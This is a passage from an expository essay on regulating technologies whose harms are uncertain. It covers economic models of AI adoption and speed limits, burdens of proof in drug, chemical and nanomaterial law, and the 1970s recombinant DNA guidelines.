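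In one sector, a harmful new technology would do damage worth twice the sector's output. If the old technology produces 1 a year, switching adds 0.25 a year. If the sector puts the probability that the new technology is harmful at 10%, switching also brings a 0.5% chance each year of getting stuck with a harmful technology. The lost output and future damage would then total about 96, so the expected loss is 0.48 a year. That is more than the 0.25 gain, so the sector should wait. At a probability of 5%, the expected loss is 0.24 a year and the sector should switch. The probability would take about seven and a half years without a disaster to fall that far. By then the new technology's advantage would have grown, and about 78% of all sectors should have adopted it.

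Acemoglu and Lensman found that a faster-growing technology can deserve slower adoption. If the new technology's growth rate, gN, rises from 0.03 to 0.04, the share of sectors that should adopt it when the believed chance of disaster is 10% falls from 13% to 7%. Faster growth makes a lasting disaster worse, because damage grows with the technology's power. It also makes a short delay matter less relative to the gains still to come. The version published a year later (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) states that damage must be large as well as proportional to productivity for this result to hold. Faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over time, which can favour quicker adoption in the early years.

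Acemoglu and Lensman started from a 20% chance of disaster from AI and assumed that half the sectors would be unable to switch back. With their figures, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology grows faster. These durations are illustrations, not forecasts, because the results are sensitive to figures that nobody knows well. In the example above, raising the discount rate from 5% to 6% increases the share that should adopt from 13% to 30%.

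The chance that a sector can't switch back has a particularly large effect on adoption. Halving it would raise adoption from 13% to 53%, as would halving the belief in a disaster, because the formula multiplies μ, λ and η together. A government that cannot find out how dangerous a technology is could still make it safer to adopt, for instance by requiring hospitals to keep the old equipment working.

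The model does not show that rules should tighten as ignorance grows. Moving μ from 5% to 20% makes the planner more pessimistic but not less informed. A planner who puts the chance of disaster at 10% after decades of study should act the same way as one who puts it at 10% on a vague hunch, if they expect to learn at the same rate. To represent ignorance, the model would need something like the range that Henry and Henry used. A planner who knew only that the chance was between 5% and 20%, and acted on the upper figure, would let no sector adopt.

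Acemoglu and Lensman do give a strong reason to regulate, which is that companies bear only part of the damage. Suppose the company in the sector above would bear damage of only 1.1 times its output, while the damage to society would be 2 times the company's output. With a 10% belief, the company's expected loss is 0.20 a year, less than the 0.25 it gains, so it will switch too early. A tax of 0.28 a year would make it wait. Governments rarely know enough to set a different tax for every sector, and a uniform tax can't correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. The most dangerous sectors may adopt it first if their companies bear little of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring these sectors until a set date is better than leaving the market alone. They call this a sandbox, although it keeps some users out and does not supervise trials.

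### When people learn only by using the technology

In the Acemoglu–Lensman model, the planner learns as time passes, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. This makes waiting look good, because a delay reduces output without slowing learning. Gans (2024) examines what happens without this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He had in mind a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

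Gans's model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy using it. The planner therefore finds out for certain whether it is harmful if everyone uses it, and learns nothing if no one does. Suppose that in each period full use brings a benefit of 10 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 30, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If learning were impossible, the planner should adopt the technology only if the chance that it is harmful is below a third.

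So at a 35% chance, a planner who can't learn should not adopt the technology. The table compares this with what she could achieve by learning from use or from a laboratory.

| How the planner learns | Best adoption in the first period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot learn | None | 0 |
| From use, which she can reverse | 100% | 5.35 |
| From use, which she cannot reverse | 46% | 0.89 |
| From a laboratory that detects half of harmful technologies | None | 2.70 |
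| From a laboratory that detects all of them | None | 5.85 |

If use is reversible, the planner accepts an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period to find out whether the technology is worth keeping. In that case, uncertainty is a reason to allow the technology, as Wildavsky argued. If use is irreversible, she still adopts some of it, but much less, because whatever she adopts stays in place even if it proves harmful.

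When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from use slows down an optimistic planner and speeds up a pessimistic one, who would otherwise adopt nothing. At a 30% chance of harm, a planner who could not learn would adopt the technology everywhere. One who can learn should hold adoption to 59%, so that some harm could still be avoided if the technology proved harmful.

In the laboratory rows, testing must catch about 92% of harmful technologies to be better than reversible use, but only about 21% to be better than irreversible use. Gans expects laboratories to do well with drugs and other physical products, which behave much the same outside, and worse when the harm depends on how people respond. A chatbot might at first make exams harder to mark and discourage pupils, but later give them new ways to learn. A short trial would detect only the early effects.

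Gans also notes that learning helps only if the regulator can act on what it learns. If every company has built on the same design by the time a fault appears, nobody has a safer one to switch to. He therefore recommends paying for research on designs that the market neglects. Spending on ways to limit the damage, however, reduces the value of learning from reversible use, because there is less harm left to avoid.

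Like Wildavsky's trial and error, learning from use makes sense only if the first failures are bearable, as they are in this example, where the damage is at most 30. If they might not be, even poor laboratory testing is the better choice. The argument for allowing use is much stronger for most consumer software, because companies can update it or switch it off.

### When the developer knows more than the regulator

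Developers usually learn about a technology before regulators do. They also have a reason to continue when the rest of society would prefer to stop, because they keep the profits but share the damage with everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, asked what a regulator should do if it doesn't know what the developer will learn, how soon, or whether it will learn anything. They looked for the rule with the best worst-case result across these possibilities. This is narrower than applying maximin to the technology itself, because the regulator still has its own probability that the technology is safe.

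One of their examples shows the problem. A developer gains 1 for each unit it scales up if the technology is safe, and loses 1 per unit if it is harmful. Society has the same gains and losses, but if the technology is harmful, society also loses 0.1 times the square of the scale. A developer who is just over 50% sure that the technology is safe will scale up as far as it can.

A tax of 0.8 per unit would raise the developer's threshold to 90%, but that is not enough if nothing limits the scale. With a 90% chance that the technology is safe, society's expected gain is highest at a scale of 40, where it is 16. At a scale of 100 society has an expected loss of 20, and at 1,000 the expected loss is 9,200. A developer who is slightly more than 90% sure the technology is safe would expand beyond all these scales. Koh and Sanguanmoo call such beliefs weak optimism, meaning that the developer is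 confident enough to continue but society, with the same evidence, would stop.

The best rule in the model is a fixed fee and a hard cap on scale, with no per-unit tax below the cap. In the example, a regulator who starts out 60% sure that the technology is safe sets a cap of 5 and a fee of 1. Society's expected gain is then at least 1, counting the fee, whatever the developer learns. If the regulator places no value on the fee revenue, the cap falls to 2.5.

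The rule works because the developer is more eager to continue than society is. If bad news makes the developer stop below the cap, society would want it to stop too, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the news was. A tax on each unit could make the developer stop when society would prefer it to continue. The developer has to stop at the cap however confident it is, which limits the damage from weak optimism. A tax that rose steeply enough with scale would also limit the damage.

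In this model, the most dangerous way for a developer to learn is from the absence of disasters. When harm is rare and sudden, as with a pandemic or a market crash, a developer that has seen no disaster becomes steadily more confident and keeps expanding. Its confidence may be reasonable given the evidence, but the possible loss to society grows faster than its probability falls.

The drawback of a cap is that it also stops a developer who has excellent evidence that the technology is safe. The regulator can't identify such developers by asking, because one who is 55% sure of safety has an incentive to claim to be 95% sure. If the regulator is learning too, Koh and Sanguanmoo would let the cap change with the regulator's own beliefs.

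Whether a cap is better than a tax can depend on which users cause the harm. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studied a regulator who knows the average harm from using a product but not which users cause it. If the keenest users do the most harm, a tax mainly deters the harmless ones, so a cap on each person's use is the safest choice. If the regulator knows that the keenest users do the least harm, a uniform tax can be better, because the more harmful users give up first. Existing caps include limits on buying cold medicines that contain an ingredient of methamphetamine.

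Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, added time, so that the developer can learn both by scaling up, which is irreversible in the model, and by waiting. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It makes that path the developer's maximum and revises that limit as it learns more. They proved that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the developer learns and however much more willing to take risks the developer is than society.

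Suppose the earlier example runs for two years, with the gains and losses recurring each year. The regulator is 60% sure that the technology is safe, and expects evidence in a year's time to either raise this to 80% or lower it to 40%, with even odds. If it expected no new evidence, it would set the limit at 2.5. Because evidence is coming and the developer cannot scale back down, the best limit for the first year is only about 0.7. The limit then rises to 15 if the news is good and stays at 0.7 if the news is bad, which keeps the loss small. Waiting has option value here, as it did with the Paris forests, but the regulator allows a little of the technology instead of none.

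A developer may go more slowly than the limit allows because it has seen something worrying or wants to learn more before committing itself. Society benefits whenever the developer holds back, because the developer is more willing than society to take risks. The regulator therefore only has to stop the developer from going too fast.

Another advantage of speed limits is that the regulator will want to keep to them at every stage, so it does not have to bind itself in advance. Other rules could give the same worst-case guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that under each of them the regulator would at some point want to switch to a better rule. A developer who foresaw this could slow down or speed up to influence the change.

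Koh and Sanguanmoo also considered a regulator who uses the delay to reduce the danger, for instance by writing laws or funding safety research. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule if the danger shrinks over time. Reducing the danger is therefore a reason to go slowly even if the regulator learns nothing about whether the technology is harmful.

They do not say where the limit for AI should be. In hindsight, they judge that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The second reason is a fair argument for learning from use. The first is weaker, because in their own 2024 model a record without disasters is the kind of evidence that leads the developer to go too far.

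Their result also depends on somebody being able to measure scale and enforce the limit, which is much easier for a few large data centres than for software that anyone can copy. It depends, too, on what the regulator can find out for itself. If the technology in the example is safe but only the developer knows it, the regulator's confidence stays at 60% and the limit never rises above 2.5. A government therefore needs its own testers to relax its limits safely, because it cannot rely on the developer to report test results truthfully.

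## Who should carry the burden of proof, and what nanomaterials show

A government that cannot trust developers to report test results truthfully has to decide what to demand from them and what to do if the results are missing or unclear. Lawyers treat this as a question about the burden of proof, which covers who must supply the evidence, who must persuade the decision-maker, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In an ordinary civil trial, the duty to supply evidence can shift between the parties, but the duty to persuade stays with one party, which loses if the judge cannot decide.

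### When neither side can prove its case

Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 50 and might cause a harm of 1,000. It breaks even if the chance of harm is 5%. Experts can say only that the chance is between 1% and 20%, so the expected value of allowing the technology could be anything from a gain of 40 to a loss of 150. A developer who has to prove that the technology is safe enough can't do so, because the chance of harm could be above 5%, and a regulator who has to prove that it is too dangerous can't do so either, because the chance could be below 5%. So whichever side has the burden of proof loses, even though the evidence is the same.

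Who carries the burden of proof matters more as uncertainty grows. The table covers ten hypothetical technologies with these benefits and harms, for which the experts' best guesses of the chance of harm are 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. It shows how many would go ahead if the guesses could be wrong by a little or a lot.

| Possible error in each guess, either way | Allowed if the developer must prove safety | Allowed if the regulator must prove danger |
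|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 4 | 5 |
| 2.5 points | 2 | 7 |
| 4.5 points | 0 | 9 |

The two rules give different results for one technology in the first row, the one with a best guess of exactly 5%, and for nine in the last row. Greater uncertainty therefore makes regulation stricter under one burden of proof and looser under the other, even if nobody's attitude to risk has changed.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a technology's safety. Suppose the developer would keep the whole gain of 50 as profit, and a study has a 60% chance of showing that the technology is safe enough and a 40% chance of showing that it isn't. A developer who must prove safety before selling would pay up to 30 for the study, because it offers a 60% chance of earning the 50. A developer who can sell until the regulator proves danger gains nothing from the study and has a 40%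 chance of losing the 50, so it would pay up to 20 to avoid the study.

This is a strong argument for making developers supply the evidence, but the duty can also keep good products off the market. If the developer could keep only 5 of the benefit, the study would be worth 3 to it. The developer would then drop the technology if testing cost 4, even though the public might have gained as much as 40.

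### Drugs, benzene and industrial chemicals

American drug law has tried both defaults, first allowing sales unless the regulator objected and later banning them until it approved. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after sending its safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept it off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, while in other countries the drug caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies. In 1962 Congress required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it, so a drug would now stay off the market if the agency did nothing.

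The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of this change in a 1973 article. About 40 drugs based on new chemicals reached the American market each year before the amendments, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the market's earlier growth to predict how many new drugs companies would otherwise have introduced, and attributed the whole drop to the law. He also found little sign that the law had saved patients much money on useless drugs. He estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

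Later economists agreed that the law had slowed innovation but thought Peltzman had blamed it for too much. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so something other than the amendments, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, must explain part of the American decline. Useless drugs had also been common before the amendments. When the FDA reviewed drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years without noticing that they didn't work.

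In the benzene case, the burden fell on the regulator. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace limits, cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had little direct evidence of harm at 10, but it reasoned that nobody could show a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four justices held that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers at a significant risk. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA a choice that belonged to legislators.

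The four justices' test combined two probabilities, the chance of harm and OSHA's confidence that the risk was significant. The leading opinion suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might count as significant and one in a billion would not. OSHA only had to be more than 50% confident that the risk was significant, and it could lean towards caution in reading the data. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that workers would bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

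In 1987 OSHA estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and it reinstated the limit of 1. The burden of proof set by the court led the agency to produce much better evidence, but this took nine years. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that workers' exposures during those years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

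The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a similar burden for industrial chemicals. In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Congress declared that manufacturers should develop the data on their chemicals. But it let companies go on selling the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use unless the EPA proved that one posed an unreasonable risk. Before ordering a test, the agency usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard without test data. By 2005 it had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it and hand over any data it had, which usually included no health tests. If the EPA did nothing, the company could go ahead.

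Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first showing danger, and it has to reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone sells it. If it has too little information to judge, it must restrict the chemical. For chemicals already on sale, the EPA still has to prove its case, but it no longer has to show that its remedy is the least burdensome one. That requirement had helped defeat the agency's 1989 asbestos ban in court.

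The European Union went further with REACH, which took effect in 2007 under the slogan "no data, no market". A company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year until it has registered the substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supplied data on it. The required tests increase with the tonnage, and old chemicals need registration as well as new ones. But companies don't have to prove that everything they register is safe. Officials who want to restrict a chemical usually have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The exception is a list of especially worrying substances, for which a company must persuade officials to let it continue.

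| Law | Who supplies the evidence | Who has to make the case | If the evidence settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938–1962 | Company | FDA, within a deadline | Company may sell |
| US drugs since 1962 | Company | Company | Drug stays off the market |
| US workplace limits since 1980 | Mostly OSHA | OSHA | Old limit stays |
| US new chemicals, 1976–2016 | Company, if it has any | EPA, within a deadline | Company may sell |
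| US new chemicals since 2016 | Company, if the EPA orders tests | EPA, before any sale | EPA restricts the chemical |
| EU chemicals since 2007 | Company | Officials, with some exceptions | Company may sell what it has registered |

### Asking American companies for data

Nanomaterials are a hard case for all these laws, because a familiar substance can behave differently when its particles are small enough. The nanoscale runs from about 1 to 100 nanometres, and a human hair is at least 80,000 nanometres wide. Small particles have far more surface for their weight, which can make them more reactive, and some can reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot.

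The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering studied nanomaterials for the British government in 2004. They rejected the moratorium that the campaigning organisation ETC Group had called for, but advised regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, so that a manufacturer would have to test it again. They also wanted factories to avoid releasing nanoparticles as far as possible until scientists knew more. Manufacturers would have had to supply the evidence, but most could have kept selling in the meantime.

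The EPA, by contrast, defines a chemical by its molecules, whatever the size of the particles, as it explained in its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Nanoscale titanium dioxide therefore counted as an existing chemical, which companies could sell without a new review. Carbon nanotubes, microscopic cylinders of carbon, counted as new because their structure differs from graphite's. Materials that raised similar safety questions thus faced different burdens of proof.

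To learn about nanomaterials already in use, the EPA started a voluntary programme in January 2008. Its staff approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. In the basic track, the EPA asked companies for information they already had, and in the in-depth track, it asked them to sponsor new tests. By December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, but very few had sent toxicity studies. Only four companies had joined the in-depth track. The EPA concluded that most companies were not inclined to test voluntarily. A similar British scheme had received 11 submissions since 2006.

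The developer in the earlier example who could already sell behaved the same way. All four companies that agreed to test worked with carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle, and nanotubes were the main materials the EPA could keep off the market. Four companies are too few to prove much, but they fit the pattern.

The EPA compared the submissions with two public databases and estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The estimate is rough because the databases included foreign suppliers and relied on what companies said about their own products. The agency still called the programme a success because it had learned much about uses and safety practices in less than a year. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, disagreed in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009).

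The EPA did not issue a compulsory rule until 2017, twelve years after its first public meeting on nanomaterials. The Environmental Defense Fund (2017) blamed the delay on opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government. Under *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), companies must report once on each nanoscale form of an existing chemical. They must describe how much they make, how people might come into contact with it, and any health data they have, but they do not have to run new tests. The agency explains in *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* that the request does not imply that the materials are harmful.

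By May 2025 the agency had received 90 reports under the rule, according to the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), fewer than the 123 materials that companies reported voluntarily in 2008. The totals are not quite comparable, because many of the materials reported in 2008 were still in the laboratory, and the rule exempts materials that companies have already reported as new chemicals.

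The rule was at least cheap. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024), the EPA estimated that it would take 16 companies a total of 959 hours and $69,280 a year. Its earlier estimate was about 40,000 hours. The agency lowered the figure partly because it changed its method of calculation and partly because it had received fewer reports than it expected.

The EPA learned of more nanomaterials through its reviews of new chemicals. It has received almost 300 notices about nanoscale materials since 2005, and companies could not start selling these materials before the agency had a chance to intervene. The EPA has often required workers to wear protective equipment, forbidden releases into rivers and lakes, and limited how companies may use the material. It has also ordered some tests. According to the OECD survey, the agency imposed the restrictions because it had too little data.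 A company that wants looser conditions therefore has a reason to produce more data.

### "No data, no market" in practice

Since January 2020, REACH has required companies to describe each nanoform of a substance, a version with a particular size, shape and surface, and to supply data showing that people can use it safely. ECHA expected new registrations for about 300 substances. Chemycal (2020), a chemicals news service, reported that less than two months after the requirement began, ECHA had received 95 submissions covering 36 substances, and half of the files had failed a basic completeness check. According to CosmeticOBS, a site that covers the cosmetics industry, ECHA reminded companies that nanoforms without a valid registration were on the market illegally.

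Some of the missing registrations may never have been required. The Nanotechnology Industries Association reports that the pigment industry checked the pigments, dyes and fillers that a European register listed as nanomaterials, and judged 30% of those entries wrong. But even if 30% of all 300 were wrong, companies would have registered only 36 of the remaining 210.

Five years later, Germany's Federal Environment Ministry said in *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) that many files still lacked required data, including basic facts about what the material was. The German pigment industry told the authorities that its files were complete, according to *REACH-Verordnung, Nano* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. In *Five years on* (2026), ECHA was more positive about chemicals regulation as a whole and found steady progress in registering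 and managing substances.

The German authorities found several causes that a stricter burden of proof would not remove. Scientists lack suitable tests for some of the data required on nanoforms. Companies can't tell which nanoforms are similar enough to register together, and ECHA has reviewed more than 1,000 papers in search of a workable definition. The authorities also found gaps in the law. A company does not have to update an old file, and a manufacturer that buys an ordinary powder and turns it into a nanoform does not have to register the result. ECHA had checked only a few files in detail.

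REACH therefore required companies to supply evidence but did not consistently rule against them when they failed to do so. Strictly enforcing "no data, no market" in 2020 could have removed pigments and fillers that industries had used for decades, and in some cases nobody had a suitable test to produce the missing data. Like other controls, a burden of proof is subject to Collingridge's dilemma, since officials could have enforced it more easily before the materials were in thousands of products.

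The EU rule still required more useful data than the American reporting rule did. European companies must commission hazard tests if they have no results, whereas American companies only have to report what they already know. Testing also costs much more than reporting, since a single 90-day inhalation study in rats can cost more than €100,000. Results on both continents suggest that companies supply data mainly when they believe they can't sell without it. The EPA's reviews of new chemicals were better at getting data than its voluntary programme or its reporting rule, and Europe's rule would have worked better if more companies had expected ECHA to enforce it.

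### What toxicologists found

Carbon nanotubes worried toxicologists from the start because some of them resemble asbestos fibres. Cells in the lungs clear away particles by swallowing them. If a fibre is thin enough to reach deep into the lungs, too long for a cell to swallow and too durable to dissolve, it stays there and causes inflammation. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues injected nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice, where the lining is similar to the one around the lungs. Long nanotubes caused the same kind of inflammation and scarring as long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not.

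In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed one stiff, needle-like type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and found too little evidence to classify the others. In 2024 the EU went further, following a German proposal, and classed multi-walled tubes at least 30 nanometres wide and 5 micrometres long as presumed human carcinogens. The evidence supported the early fear about some nanotubes but not about many others.

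The evidence comes mostly from rodents. In 2014 the cancer agency had no studies of cancer in exposed workers, and asbestos cancers usually take decades to appear, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety so far. Exposure may be low enough to keep the risk small even if the nanotubes are hazardous. Austrian researchers shredded batteries containing single-walled nanotubes and measured concentrations in the air below the recommended American limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre. A nanotube manufacturer commissioned the work, which was done in a laboratory, and the OECD survey notes that measurements in real recycling plants are still needed.

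In the 2000s, before most of this evidence existed, the US EPA was requiring respirators and gloves for workers handling some new nanomaterials, including carbon nanotubes. If the long tubes had proved harmless, companies would have spent money on unnecessary equipment and given up some uses of the material. The precaution was good because it was cheap and let companies keep making the product.

Titanium dioxide is a harder case because the EU reached opposite results on it under different burdens. Manufacturers used a pigment form, which contains some nanoparticles, to whiten foods such as sweets and sauces. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out DNA damage and so could not set a safe daily intake. The EU banned the additive from food in 2022. Canadian officials reviewed much the same evidence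 that year and found no conclusive proof of a danger, and the American FDA still allows it. In 2023 a joint expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization saw no need for a numerical limit on intake.

The disagreement is partly about how to read particular studies and partly about who loses when the studies are inconclusive. The European authority treated its inability to exclude harm as decisive, while the Canadian officials looked for positive evidence of harm. Because the pigment only changes the colour of food, Europeans lost little from the food ban. The EU provisionally let drug makers keep using it, since replacing it in thousands of medicines could have caused shortages.

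Officials carried the burden of proof for the label on titanium dioxide powder. In 2016, France proposed that the EU classify the substance as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's scientific committee preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, and the European Commission adopted that category in 2019 for powders in which at least 1% of the particles are 10 micrometres wide or less. The classification covers ordinary fine dust as well as nanoparticles, because 10 micrometres is a hundred times the upper end of the nanoscale.

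Manufacturers and users of the powder sued. The main dispute was about a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing large amounts of dust. If the dust had overwhelmed their lungs, the tumours would be weaker evidence of a risk to people who inhale much smaller amounts. To judge this, the committee had to estimate how much space the particles took up in the lungs, which depended on their density. Particles clump together, and the gaps in the clumps make them take up more space than the same weight of separate particles. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022, holding that the committee had used too high a density.

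In August 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed appeals by France and the Commission (*The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). It found that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, since that was a scientific question, but agreed that the committee had not considered every relevant factor. The legal news site Mondaq reports that one of the court's advisers had recommended the opposite result six months earlier.

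The judges ruled against the officials for not properly assessing a key study. They did not find that the powder was safe to inhale. Manufacturers of the food additive lost because nobody could show that it was safe. The cases differ in other ways, since swallowing a particle is not the same as inhaling it, and a ban is stricter than a label. But in both cases the evidence was inconclusive, and the side with the burden of proof lost.

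The General Court had also held that officials may classify a substance as carcinogenic only if it has an intrinsic property of causing cancer, and it thought tumours from dust overload didn't meet this condition. The Court of Justice left that point undecided. The question matters for nanomaterials because their dangers often depend on size and shape rather than chemistry, as with nanotubes.

### Who should lose when the evidence runs out

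Developers should usually supply the evidence, because they know their products best and, as the American voluntary programme showed, have little reason to test unless they have to. Testing can cost too much for products sold in small quantities, so a government could share the cost or, as the EU does at low tonnages, require fewer tests.

It is harder to decide who should lose when the tests are inconclusive. One reasonable rule is to compare the worst mistake on each side and decide against the side whose mistake would be worse. In the opening example, wrongly allowing the technology could cause a loss of 150 and wrongly blocking it a loss of 40, so the developer should lose. If the benefit were 150 instead of 50, the break-even chance would rise to 15%, which is still inside the range of 1% to 20%, so neither side could prove its case. But wrongly allowing the technology could then cause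 a loss of only 50, and wrongly blocking it a loss of 140, so the regulator should lose.

Under this rule, wider uncertainty about a rare but large harm usually moves the burden towards the developer, because the low estimate of its probability has little room to fall and the high estimate has a lot of room to rise. If the range in the second example widened to between 1% and 50%, wrongly allowing the technology could cost 350, so the developer should carry the burden after all. Uncertainty about the benefit can have the opposite effect. If the benefit might be as high as 500, wrongly blocking the technology could cost 490.

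By this test, the ban on the food additive was defensible, because Europeans gave up little more than whiter sweets. The test would have given little support for banning the same pigment from medicines. Its weakness is that it depends on the ends of the range, where the evidence is thinnest, so both sides will argue for extreme figures. It also ignores intermediate options, such as the protective equipment that the EPA required for nanotubes.

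The American legal scholar Douglas Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, thinks each side of the debate recognizes only part of the uncertainty. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis stress the complexity of markets, so they would place the burden of proof on the regulator. Supporters of precaution would place it on the company because they stress the complexity of nature. Kysar proposes that companies instead post an environmental assurance bond, which is money put up in advance against the harm they might cause. They could then go ahead without proving that their product is safe.

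A bond can also give a company that is already selling a reason to pay for research that it preferred to avoid when it could sell without a bond. Suppose officials set the bond at 200, the highest expected harm in the opening example (20% of 1,000), and tying up the money costs the company 5% a year, or 10. If a study showed that the chance of harm was no more than 4%, the bond would fall to 40 and the annual cost to 2, saving the company 8 a year.

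American coal companies must already post such bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. Damaged land is easy to see, and the company responsible is usually obvious. Bonds for nanotubes would be more difficult. A bond of 200 would not cover a harm of 1,000, and a small company might not be able to raise even 200. Officials might also have to hold the money for 40 years in case workers fell ill, and a worker who did fall ill would still have to prove that nanotubes were the cause.

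## Whether strict early rules are later relaxed, judged by recombinant DNA

A bond like this would shrink as evidence of safety came in, but most rules stay in place until somebody changes them. Thierer and other permissive writers think that happens too rarely. American rules on recombinant DNA are a good test of that claim. In the 1970s scientists and officials put strict limits on experiments that had never hurt anyone, and within a few years the limits looked too strict.

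To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and splices in DNA from another organism, such as a frog or a person. The biologist then puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA each time it divides. The bacterium usually gains one gene or less and keeps thousands of its own.

### The moratorium, Asilomar and the guidelines

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Most laboratories used the bacterium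 *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread. The group said its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

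About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who took part, told Michigan Public (2025) that most of them were more excited about the work than worried by it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most experiments go ahead, with precautions matched to their estimated risk.

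The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had set up the advisory committee requested in the letter. The committee first met the day after the conference. In June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that were stricter than Asilomar's recommendations, according to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They banned some experiments and set levels of physical and biological containment for the rest.

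The lowest of the four physical containment levels, P1, was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At P2, scientists used safety cabinets for some operations, and at P3, air flowed into the laboratory from outside so that germs would not drift out. At P4, the highest level, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

Biological containment meant using bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, relied on a weak laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. For EK2, scientists had to weaken K-12 further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile. The rules allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to be able to pass on the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions. Since a millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, about ten might still do so. EK3 strains needed more tests to confirm their weakness.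 A scientist who wanted to clone random pieces of bird DNA in K-12 needed P3 with EK2. For human DNA, the requirement rose to P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3.

### The dispute in Cambridge

In June 1976 a Boston newspaper reported that Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard biologists opposed it, as did the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had spent years picking fights with the university. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how Vellucci turned a question about research policy into one about public health. Cities had wide powers to stop anything that endangered their residents' health, and Vellucci wanted to know why scientists should do such work in one of the country's most crowded cities.

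On July 7 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, published by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. The council later extended the moratorium by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

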